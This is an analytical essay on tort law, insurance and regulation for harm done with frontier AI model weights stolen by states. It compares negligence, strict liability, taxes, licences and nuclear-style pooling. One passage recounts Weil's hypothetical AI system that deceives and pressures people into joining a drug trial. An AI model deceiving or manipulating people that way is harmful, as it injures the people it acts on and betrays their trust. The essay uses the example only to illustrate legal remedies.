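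The ruling would help victims of a stolen model in two ways. The court held that the laboratories had a duty even though a criminal had sent the letters and Stevens was a stranger to them. It also held that the duty grows with the risk, so a court that followed the ruling might expect far better security for a model that could help someone make a weapon than for an ordinary company's files.

A developer could match the security of all its competitors and still be negligent, because a court can find a whole industry careless. The leading developers have apparently not reached SL4, the security level meant to stop routine state operations, so one that lost its weights to such an operation might have trouble proving that it had been careful. A victim would need strict liability only if the developer had taken every precaution worth taking.

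Strict liability might protect fewer people than negligence does. Justice Wells, dissenting in the anthrax case, would have applied strict liability for very dangerous activities, but only to people the laboratory should have recognised as likely to be harmed. He did not think that included the general public. Almost anyone who depends on a computer could be a victim of a stolen model, so a court that took his approach might leave most of them without a claim.

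The anthrax case is also relevant to models that developers lend to the government. Stevens's widow dropped her strict liability claim against the United States after its lawyers argued that the government had not consented to such claims. If a state stole weights from a government laboratory such as Los Alamos, victims could sue the government for negligence, but a strict liability claim would probably meet the same objection. They might still sue the developer for sending the weights there.

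### The tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts impose strict liability for a short list of activities, and blasting is the usual example. To decide whether a new activity belongs on the list, they often consult the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts don't have to follow a Restatement, and different states follow different editions.

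The Second Restatement, from 1977, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous: a high degree of risk, the likelihood of great harm, the inability of reasonable care to eliminate the risk, how uncommon the activity is, how unsuitable the place is, and how far the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. An activity need not meet all six. A judge decides this question, whereas a jury usually decides whether a defendant was negligent.

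A burglary in Alaska is a closer parallel to model theft than blasting is. In December 1973, four young men broke into an explosives storage site outside Anchorage, set a charge and fled, apparently to hide an earlier theft. About 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up, damaging buildings more than two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies responsible for the explosives strictly liable. The court relied on an older rule that covers all storage of explosives, but added that it would probably have reached the same result under the six factors. It also said the factors might be needed for "unique hazards", which would presumably include model weights.

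| Factor | Explosives near Anchorage | Stored frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Met | Unclear, since there is no long record of thefts |
| Likelihood of great harm | Met | Met if the model could help with weapons or major cyberattacks |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Met | Met for a state's top-priority operations, doubtful for routine ones |
| Uncommon activity | Met | Probably met today |
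| Unsuitable place | Debatable | Barely relevant |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Met | Disputed |

A developer's best answer to a negligence claim is that no security it could afford would have kept the state out. But that is also the victim's best evidence for strict liability, because it suggests that reasonable care could not eliminate the risk. If the developer argues instead that good security does stop states, it has to explain why its own did not.

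Location mattered in the Alaska case because an explosion injures people nearby. The companies pointed out that the government had set the land aside for explosives and that their storage site apparently complied with federal location rules, but they still lost. Moving a data centre into the desert would not protect anyone from a stolen model. A court could adapt the factor by asking whether the weights were on a network with an outside connection, though that question is about how careful the developer was.

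The official comments on value to the community are mostly about places whose economies depend on a dangerous industry. In Texas and Oklahoma, for example, courts do not treat a properly run oil well as abnormally dangerous, at least in the countryside. For the same reason, a California court might be reluctant to classify AI development as abnormally dangerous, although the state's courts did hold an oil driller strictly liable in a residential part of Los Angeles. Ramakrishnan also wants courts to count benefits to people far from the developer.

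In 2010, the Third Restatement replaced the six factors with two conditions (Shavell, 2018, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*). The activity must be uncommon, and it must pose a serious, foreseeable danger of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". A stolen model used for surveillance or fraud might cause no physical harm.

The words "by all actors" may be an even bigger obstacle. Blasting can throw a rock through a window even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, but stored weights hurt nobody unless someone misuses them. A state that steals a model to attack hospitals is not taking reasonable care. If the thief counts as one of the actors, storing weights does not meet the test, however poor the defences against states are.

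Gun cases support this reading. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them, because the danger lies in the misuse. North Carolina's highest court has ruled that merely possessing a legal but dangerous item does not make the owner automatically liable when someone else takes it and commits a crime.

A victim could reply that those who stored the explosives in the Alaska case were held strictly liable even though thieves set them off. But explosives can also go off by accident, so storing them was dangerous even without thieves. The victim would have to persuade a court to treat a hostile state as a permanent part of the developer's surroundings, much as a dam builder has to expect floods. The argument is reasonable, but it would extend the law beyond these cases.

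### What counts as common

Under both Restatements, courts consider whether the activity is common. Weil includes being uncommon in his description of the category and thinks frontier development fits it. According to an official comment, high explosives count as uncommon because only a "comparatively small number of persons" make, store or use them. Even fewer companies hold frontier models.

But courts have read "common" much more widely than this. Shavell reports that the Third Restatement counts an activity as common if a large fraction of the community engages in it, as with driving, or if it is pervasive in the community, even if only one company does it. Supplying gas can therefore count as common, because a gas company's pipes run everywhere. Courts have also found that running a dam, spraying pesticides, storing petroleum and putting on firework displays are common activities, though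 some courts have disagreed about pesticides.

A developer could compare itself to a gas company, but the comparison fits the service it sells better than the storage of its weights. Its customers are everywhere and use its models all day. The weights, however, stay on a limited number of guarded computers, whereas gas pipes bring the danger to each house.

The result may depend on whether the court describes the activity as storing an AI model, which anyone with a good computer can do, or as storing an unreleased model that can break into a power grid, which is rare. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to more developers, including some outside the United States, which would make it harder to call even the second activity uncommon.

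Shavell thinks the law should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon for strict liability to apply. Suppose one person in a town does something dangerous, and strict liability would usefully reduce the risk. If a hundred people start doing the same thing, each is as dangerous as before and the town faces far more accidents, yet none of them is strictly liable because the activity is now common. He finds no other country that limits strict liability in this way. He traces the requirement to the First Restatement of 1938, whose advisers seem to have invented it, since it did not reflect existing law.

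His criticism applies well to unreleased models. If 20 companies each held a private model that could cause a catastrophe, a state would have 20 places to try to steal one, which would be a poor reason to stop holding the companies liable. The criticism applies less well to a model that has become common because anyone can download an equivalent. Stealing that model adds almost no harm, so its developer should pay almost nothing for the theft anyway. A court could handle both cases correctly by asking how much danger the theft added, without asking whether such models were common.

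### When the harm happens far from the theft

Even if storing weights were abnormally dangerous, the developer could argue that the state's actions were a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and an injury. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, warned that courts might treat deliberate misuse of AI as a superseding cause and leave victims without compensation.

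The companies in Alaska made the same argument and lost. They knew that thieves had broken into their storage site at least six times before, and the Supreme Court of Alaska did not find it extraordinary that burglars would destroy a building to hide a theft. The harm, an explosion at the site, was also the kind that the storage threatened. The court put the loss on the companies, which had created the risk for their own benefit, rather than on the people who merely suffered from it.

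An Indiana case had the opposite outcome. Thieves took about forty sticks of dynamite that a quarry company had stored in Kentucky. About three weeks later, in February 1975, dynamite exploded at the home of Charles Bridges in Indiana, killing his 12-year-old son and injuring Bridges and another son. In *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc.* (1981), the Supreme Court of Indiana restored the trial court's ruling for the company. According to Casebriefs, the court treated the theft as a superseding cause because the explosion came weeks later and over a hundred miles away, and because the company had promptly reported the loss. The court also declined to call all storage of dynamite ultrahazardous, leaving that question to be decided case by case.

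A stolen model looks more like the dynamite in Indiana, because the state would take the weights home, perhaps retrain the model for months, and then use it against people on another continent. If distance and delay are enough to end liability, the developer will nearly always avoid it.

The kind of risk, however, supports holding the developer liable. People worry about stored dynamite mainly because it may explode where it is, but they guard model weights because someone may steal them and use them elsewhere. Harm caused by stolen weights is therefore exactly the harm that made storing them dangerous. Under the Alaskan court's reasoning, a theft that the developer had expected for years should not break the chain of causation.

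Victims have firmer support in a negligence case. Ramakrishnan cites a section of the Second Restatement under which a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A victim could use this rule against a developer that had poor security or should have deleted the model, but not against one that was careful in every respect.

If courts followed Indiana in giving weight to a prompt report, reporting a theft within a day might help a developer defeat a later claim. This would partly offset the incentive to keep quiet.

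### Reservoirs and databases

The general idea of strict liability for dangerous things comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Water from a reservoir that John Rylands had built on his land broke through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mines. Rylands had to pay although he was not at fault. As Shavell describes the English rule, it applies when someone brings onto their land a thing that would be dangerous if it escaped, and uses the land in a "non-natural" way, which mostly means with an unusually high risk.

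Model weights fit this rule only loosely. They do not escape as water does, since the developer still has them after the theft, and the danger has little to do with the land where the computers stand. English courts have also generally excused defendants when a stranger's unforeseeable act caused the escape. In *Rickards v. Lothian*, a 1913 case from Australia, a malicious intruder made a bathroom overflow and ruined a dealer's books two floors below, and the building's manager was not liable. Shavell explains the result by the low risk of ordinary bathrooms, and that reasoning would not protect the owner of something much more dangerous. The excuse might also fail for stolen weights because theft by a state is easy to foresee.

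In her 2007 article *Reservoirs of Danger*, the law professor Danielle Keats Citron applied *Rylands* to information. Companies had begun to collect huge databases of personal details, and thieves used leaked data to steal people's identities. Citron compared these databases to the reservoirs of the industrial age and argued that their operators should be strictly liable for leaks. She reasoned that some leaks would happen despite careful security, and that the threats changed too fast for courts to settle what reasonable care required. Strict liability would also give operators a reason to collect and keep less data.

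Her argument comes close to the case for holding developers liable. She accepts that security will sometimes fail and would use liability to reduce how much there is to steal. She also addresses thieves who use copied information to harm third parties, which is the feature that makes weights fit poorly with the older cases. But a database operator knows whose information it holds and can warn them, while a stolen model may harm anyone. American courts have not adopted her rule, and suits over data breaches still rest mostly on negligence, contract and consumer statutes. A developer would cite that record against any attempt to extend strict liability to weights.

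Some scholars have recently proposed letting courts extend strict liability case by case. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would have them ask what kind of risk remains despite reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not apply strict liability to AI financial advice, because the remaining risk is a market crash that would hit everyone at once and be beyond the adviser's control. Theft by a state is a mixed case under this test. A developer cannot control the state, but it can reduce the risk by holding fewer models or keeping them at fewer sites. It is much more doubtful that anyone could insure so large a loss.

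### Why product liability does not reach a stored model

Product liability in some cases makes a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness, but it does not cover a model stolen from storage, because the developer has not sold or distributed it. A state could also steal the weights of a model on its way to a government laboratory, one lent privately to a tester, or one that the developer uses only for its own work, and Ramakrishnan finds the same gap in each case.

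Classifying AI as a product would not fill this gap. Courts have not settled whether AI is a product, although a federal trial court in Florida treated a company's chatbots as products in 2025. Some states have extended product liability to leases and other transfers without a sale. But Ramakrishnan points out that these transfers all involved businesses in a chain of distribution with a commercial motive, and a theft is not part of any such chain.

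A victim might have a slightly stronger claim if the developer was already selling access to the same model. The developer could respond that it sold customers answers from its servers and never offered the model itself, which the state stole, for sale. The victim would also have to identify a defect. They could argue that a thief could easily remove the model's safety training, but nobody yet knows how to build a model that reliably resists this, so the victim would have difficulty proposing a safer design.

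### Bills and proposals

Legislatures can make developers liable without fitting stolen weights into any of these categories. In a November 2023 statement to US senators, Arnold suggested that Congress consider either holding developers strictly liable for malicious use of stolen systems and of published weights, or creating a duty to keep weights secure.

A careful developer would be liable only under strict liability, because under negligence a developer that met its duty of care would owe nothing. Arnold also suggested pairing strict liability with a "safe harbor", which would protect developers that meet certain conditions. If the condition were good security, a careful developer would again owe nothing, as under negligence. A condition based on activity would be more useful. For example, the law could protect a developer that deleted unused models and kept the rest at no more than two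 sites.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. That could help people injured by a chatbot, but a law built on product liability would not cover stored weights unless it also applied to models that nobody had sold or distributed. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Congress could also prevent the states from acting. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. He expected it to remove emerging forms of accountability without replacing them. Arnold had advised Congress to include a provision preserving state claims in any federal AI law.

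The most ambitious proposal for the states is the July 2026 model bill, which has no force until a legislature enacts it. According to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months.

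The summary does not mention theft. It describes a developer as strictly liable for all catastrophic harm "caused by its model", and a victim could argue that a stolen copy is still the developer's model. The developer would reply that the state caused the harm, or that a copy the state had retrained was no longer the developer's model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the summary explicitly keeps it liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from later versions for five years after release. A theft is not a release, so a legislature that wanted developers to be liable for harm from stolen models would be wise to say so explicitly.

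These thresholds would make it easier to predict which developers are covered. Ramakrishnan objects that nobody can draw a clear line between abnormally dangerous abilities and ordinary ones, and counting arithmetic operations partly avoids that dispute. But a small, efficient model below the limit might be just as useful to a thief. Liability also jumps suddenly at the damage threshold. If a theft led only to property damage, a careful developer would owe nothing under the bill for $900 million in damage but could owe the full $1.1 billion if the damage reached that amount.

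The bill would exempt companies that provide infrastructure, which should reduce the risk that data-centre firms stop serving developers, as DuPont stopped serving implant makers. It would also void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. This could prevent a developer from making a data-centre firm pay for a theft from the firm's own building, even though the firm may be in the best position to prevent the theft. The bill leaves existing negligence claims in place, so victims could still sue a careless firm directly.

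*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that different uses and harms of AI call for different rules, among them negligence, product liability, strict liability and new statutes. A legislature could keep negligence for chatbots that give bad advice and adopt strict liability only for cases where a developer's weights are stolen. This would avoid Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability discourages developers from giving customers useful answers, because a developer's liability for theft would not depend on how freely its model answers customers.

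Illinois is considering the opposite approach in SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability. A limit would change little for a careful developer, which already owes nothing under negligence when a state steals its model, but it could protect less careful ones. For instance, a law that protected every developer that had not been reckless would excuse one whose security was merely poor. It would also weaken the incentive to buy protection that works against criminals and routine state operations.

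## When the damage is more than the developer can pay

Even if a legislature makes developers strictly liable for harm done with stolen models, a developer cannot pay more than it owns. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Shavell analysed the problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that owns $30 billion loses $30 billion whether a court orders it to pay $40 billion or $400 billion, so it ignores any damages above $30 billion when it decides how much risk to run.

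### The example with limited assets

Under strict liability, a developer that can pay for all the harm counts the cost of one more model as x + p(x)h, where x is its spending on care and p(x)h is the expected harm. If its assets, A, are less than h, it counts only x + p(x)A, so it spends too little on care and holds too many models.

The earlier example assumed that the developer could pay for the full $100 billion of harm. If it has only $30 billion, then with a 2 per cent chance of theft it expects to pay $0.6 billion per model instead of $2 billion.

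| Model's earnings | Basic security | Profit if the developer can pay $100bn | Profit if it has only $30bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6bn | $0.1bn | $3.9bn | $5.3bn |
| $3bn | $0.1bn | $0.9bn | $2.3bn |
| $1bn | $0.1bn | −$1.1bn | $0.3bn |

The third model now makes money, so the developer holds it. The total for society falls from $4.8 billion to $3.7 billion, which is also the total under negligence. Victims still receive up to $30 billion after a theft, but strict liability no longer limits the number of models. It would limit the number only if the developer had more than $45 billion to lose.

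Shavell points out that incentives weaken most for precautions that matter only in a very large accident, such as an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. A developer's equivalent might be leaving a dangerous ability out of a model. If that reduced the harm of a theft from $100 billion to $40 billion, it would prevent $1.2 billion of expected harm per model. The developer in the example would save nothing, because either sum would bankrupt it.

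### Which developers could pay

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, looked at AI developers' finances in mid-2025 and thought a $20 billion bill was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Several smaller developers could plausibly have failed. The survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on whether investors gave them more money.

Those figures are old, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. It could try to sell more after a disaster, but probably at a much lower price. Much of an AI start-up's value lies in software and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and in staff, who can leave. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could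 be too big*.

Strict liability also deters richer developers more than poorer ones. If a model would earn $1.5 billion, a developer with $100 billion to lose would drop it, because security and expected damages would come to $2.1 billion. A developer with $30 billion would keep it and expect to make $0.8 billion, although a theft would do the same harm. Strict liability could therefore push frontier models towards the companies least able to pay, even if nobody splits up a company on purpose.

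Trout doubts that limited assets are the main reason developers take too much risk. The standard theory counts only what a company owns today, not its future profits. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thinks competition and overconfidence matter more. If Trout is right, this is a problem for liability in general, because executives who disregard a possible loss of $20 billion will not respond much to a larger one.

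### Whether negligence works better near bankruptcy

Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule can give a developer better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt it. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A disaster would do $1 trillion of damage if the developer chose the cautious release and $5 trillion if it chose the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find that a developer that chose the cautious release had acted reasonably, and the developer would then keep its assets.

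Even a moderate chance of acquittal could be worth a lot. If the developer had $500 billion, a 1 per cent chance of losing it would cost $5 billion on average. Raising the odds of acquittal by 50 percentage points would be worth $2.5 billion. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can tell its managers that following best practice might save the company, which they cannot say under strict liability.

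His second example has a developer with $5 billion, a possible disaster that would do $200 billion of damage, and three sets of precautions.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost to society, including expected harm | Cost to a strictly liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m |
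| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $0.4bn | $205m |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic precautions. Negligence does better if a court treats the advanced precautions as reasonable care. The developer would then choose them, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than the $60 million it would expect to pay in total with the basic ones.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive precautions, which are the best for society. But by his figures, a developer that cares only about money would not adopt them, because they cost $190 million more than the basic ones and would save it only $50 million in expected damages, even if they guaranteed that it would not be found negligent. The developer would take only the basic precautions if the court required the comprehensive ones, but would take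 the advanced ones if the court set a lower standard.

Negligence loses even this advantage when extra care doesn't help. In the three-model example, a careful developer keeps all three models under negligence, as it does under strict liability if it can pay only $30 billion. A court could instead find the developer careless for keeping the third model at all, as Ramakrishnan says courts sometimes can. But the developer would still keep that model, because it would expect to pay $0.6 billion in damages and make $0.9 billion after security costs.

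Negligence is better in a narrow range between these cases. In the earlier example, extra security cuts the chance of theft from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which is worth up to $1.5 billion per model to society. A strictly liable developer with $30 billion would pay up to $0.45 billion for that security. Under negligence, if a court required the security, the developer would pay up to $0.6 billion for it to escape liability. Neither rule would get the developer to buy security costing $1 billion.

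### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages for developers who risk a disaster too large for any defendant to pay for and cause a smaller one. Courts could award these damages without finding malice or recklessness.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives and pressures people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the victims, so each receives another $20 million.

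Theft by a state is a hard case for this proposal because it may be both rare and disastrous. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen. Half of such thefts do $1 billion of harm, because defenders react quickly, and the other half do $199 billion. The expected harm is still $2 billion per model. To make a developer with $30 billion expect to pay that much, a court would have to award $170 billion after each of the smaller thefts, and the developer could not pay that either. Since the developer can pay at most $30 billion after a theft, no award can make it expect to pay more than $0.6 billion per model.

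The proposal works better if small cases are common. If the chance of a $1 billion theft were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, an award of about $18 billion after each such theft would be enough, and the developer could pay it. Weil accepts that the proposal fails if developers do not expect such "warning shots".

The smaller thefts might have to be thefts by criminals, and Weil acknowledges that the cheapest way to prevent small harms may do little to prevent large ones. A developer facing punitive damages whenever criminals stole a model would buy protection against criminals, which a state might easily get past. However, deleting a model prevents both kinds of theft, so the damages would still discourage the developer from keeping models it hardly needs.

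American law also requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. A legislature could drop that requirement, but the Supreme Court has said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages, and in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. Weil does not rely on liability alone against states, and suggests that developers may also need security rules and direct help from the government.

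### Bringing in someone else's money

Another approach is to put more money at stake. Shavell suggests in his textbook that a wealthier party should also be liable if it can control the risk. A cloud company that runs a developer's data centres might qualify, and some could pay $100 billion. But such a company might stop serving the developer, as the suppliers of implant materials did. The law could also ban anyone with too few assets from holding a frontier model. Shavell calls this a blunt tool, and in the example society would lose the first model, which is worth $3.9 billion even after subtracting the expected harm.

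Compulsory insurance lets a smaller company continue if it can afford the premium. It replaces a distant claim, which the company might never be able to pay, with a yearly bill. An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion would charge at least $2 billion per model, and the developer would drop the third model.

Insurers do not sell that much cover. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion by combining several policies. In the example, that would be just enough to make the third model unprofitable. The insurer would charge $0.4 billion per model, and the developer would still expect to lose $0.6 billion of its own money, so the third model would lose $0.1 billion after security costs. Weil put the limit lower, at about $10 billion, in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. With that much cover, the third model would make $0.1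 billion, so the developer would keep it.

The insurer also has to charge more for each extra model, because a flat premium for the whole company would not discourage the developer from adding another. The insurance requirement should begin when the developer starts training, since a state can steal a model that the developer never releases.

Insurers are particularly reluctant to cover attacks by states. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to add exclusions to stand-alone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. The exclusions had to cover war, and state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security. A quiet theft of model weights might not have either effect, but if the state then used the model to shut down a country's hospitals and power stations, that attack probably would. A developer's liability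 policy is not a cyber policy, but its insurer would have the same reason to avoid a loss that could hit thousands of customers at once.

Some insurers now avoid AI as well. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described the same trend in July. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the government to help build a market for such cover. If the law required insurance against state theft and nobody sold it, the requirement would effectively ban frontier models.

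Deliberate attacks are also hard for insurers to price. Trout compares them with kidnapping, where a victim's insurance may attract kidnappers who expect a larger ransom. This problem should be smaller when a state steals a model, because the state is not after the insurance money. But the state can still respond to better security by attacking a different developer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse of AI, and that private markets can hardly insure disasters that cost more than the low tens of billions of dollars.

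Insurers may do better once they recognise a danger. Trout finds that they price known risks fairly well, even rare ones, and that their ruinous losses come from events they had not imagined, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have had plenty of warning about the theft of model weights. Trout recommends that the government require insurance against catastrophes and encourage a specialised insurer, ideally one that developers own jointly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has some interest in the recommendation, though the company did not fund the research.

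### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, which insurers at first refused to cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes it as strict liability for reactor operators, combined with private and public insurance and a federal backstop. The operator's own insurance now pays roughly the first $500 million, and the industry as a whole pays up to about $15 billion more. All operators contribute to this second layer, whoever caused the accident, but they pay only after one happens.

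The act also caps what the industry must pay. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm an accident could do. Critics call the cap a subsidy because someone else bears any loss above it. Weil similarly objects that the act leaves the public with the risk of the largest accidents, and thinks the act makes sense only as a way to compensate victims.

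Copying the act's limits would weaken the incentive to hold fewer models. With $30 billion in assets and no cap, the developer in the example expects to pay $0.6 billion per model. A cap of $15.5 billion would reduce that to at most $0.31 billion, and the public would bear the other $1.69 billion of expected harm.

Sharing the cost reduces the charge again. Suppose five developers split the $15 billion layer equally. A theft would then cost the developer that lost the model $3.5 billion, and its expected payment would fall to about $0.07 billion per model. The developer would also have to contribute after thefts from the other four, but deleting its own third model would not reduce those payments.

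Pooling gives developers a reason to watch one another. American Nuclear Insurers, which insures the country's reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on what its inspectors find, according to Trout. A similar insurer for AI could count the sites where each developer keeps its weights. It would probably learn more than a court, because it could inspect every developer before anything went wrong.

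A new law would also have to address harm caused by a state. *Catastrophic Liability* reports that nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. A similar rule would not make a careful developer liable. The Price-Anderson Act excludes claims arising from an act of war. If a new law copied that exclusion, developers would argue that it applied to the worst uses of a stolen model.

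The government could avoid subsidizing the developer by charging for the risk it takes on. Trout suggests that the government insure what private companies cannot and set premiums according to the risk, which would in effect be a tax. In the example, a premium of $1.69 billion per model would cover the harm above the cap. The developer would also bear the $0.31 billion below the cap, so it would again face the full $2 billion, as long as pooling did not dilute its share.

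### A tax before the theft

A tax on each model works even if the developer could never pay for a disaster, because the developer only has to pay the tax. In the example, a $2 billion tax makes the third model lose $1.1 billion, whether the developer has $30 billion or $300 billion. The government could refuse permission to hold a model until the developer had paid. Shavell warns that limited assets can weaken regulation too, since a company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. Criminal penalties for holding an unregistered model would help deter companies that could not pay the fine.

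The government could keep strict liability and add a tax equal to the expected damages a developer couldn't pay. A developer with $30 billion already expects to pay $0.6 billion in damages per model, so its tax would be $1.4 billion. A developer that could pay the full $100 billion would owe no tax. Both would face the same expected total of $2 billion per model, though it might look unfair that the smaller company pays more tax.

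Weil generally prefers liability to a tax. He told Filan that a tax suits carbon dioxide because every ton does the same damage, whatever its source, and nobody can trace a particular injury to a particular ton. He thinks AI is different because two models of the same size can carry very different risks, depending on how carefully their developers built them, and a victim can often identify which model caused the harm.

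Weil's argument is weaker for theft by a state. If extra security barely lowers the risk, a tax that ignores differences in security does little harm. The risk depends more on things an official could count, such as how many models a developer holds and at how many sites. Victims may also be unable to trace a stolen model, especially if the state keeps the theft secret. If security does lower the risk substantially, his argument is stronger, because a flat tax would give developers no reason to buy extra security.

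A tax leaves victims without compensation unless the government pays them. America's oil spill fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout expects such funds to create worse incentives than any other kind of insurance, because a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one. This criticism matters less when care does little to prevent theft.

### Licences and Amodei's proposal

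A licence limits the activity directly. A regulator could refuse to let a developer train a third model, or could limit it to keeping each model at two sites. To choose well, the regulator would need to know both the model's value and its danger, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate the value. With a tax, the regulator needs to know only the expected harm, because the developer decides for itself whether the model is worth the charge. Weil suggests combining a licence with insurance. The regulator would set the amount of cover, and the developer could go ahead if it found an insurer to provide it.

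On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed limits of another kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His proposed law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He opposes a pause in development.

According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

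Amodei's plan is mainly about how AI behaves and how fast it advances, and its parts would affect theft differently. Delaying training means there is nothing to steal for a while. At a 2 per cent yearly chance of theft, a six-week delay avoids about 0.2 percentage points of risk, or $0.2 billion of expected harm in the example. Waiting between training a model and using it would not reduce the risk, because the weights already exist, and could even increase it by keeping a powerful, unreleased model in storage for longer. The outside evaluators could be more useful, because with an employee's access they could check how many copies of the weights exist and who can open them. However, they would also give a foreign intelligence service more people to bribe.

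Other recent proposals focus on release. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to protect their whole development environment against threats including well-resourced states, and for the government to be able to block dangerous deployments. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A later Anthropic draft would allow blocking a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A power to block release would not stop a developer from keeping a dangerous model for its own research, and a state could still steal that model.

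Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill in September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under a duty of care, a careful developer would owe nothing after a theft. If the override also covered claims for damages, it could stop a state from holding that developer strictly liable.

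### What a regulator would need to know

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually know more than officials about their own risks, which favours liability. With state theft, the developer knows what its model is worth and how it guards the weights, but intelligence agencies know more about which states are trying to steal them. Developers' inability to pay favours regulation, as does their chance of escaping a lawsuit, which is high if most thefts stay secret. Liability is usually cheaper to run because courts act only after harm occurs, but with so few frontier developers, regulating them should not cost much compared with the harm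 at stake. Overall, Shavell's factors favour an advance charge more strongly here than in most industries.

| Rule | What officials must estimate | Does it work if the developer has only $30bn? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The harm, after it happens | No, the developer keeps the third model |
| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require | Only if insurers sell enough cover |
| Tax on each model | The chance of theft and the harm, in advance | Yes, if the estimates are roughly right |
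| Licence | The chance, the harm and the model's value | Yes, if the estimates are roughly right |

To set the tax, a regulator would need to know the yearly chance that a state steals a model and the harm the theft would add. If it also wanted to influence the developer's decisions about the number of sites, the people with access and the model's abilities, it would need to know how these affect the chance and the harm. Intelligence agencies could help estimate the chance of theft, and tests of the model's abilities could help estimate the harm, but neither would give a precise answer.

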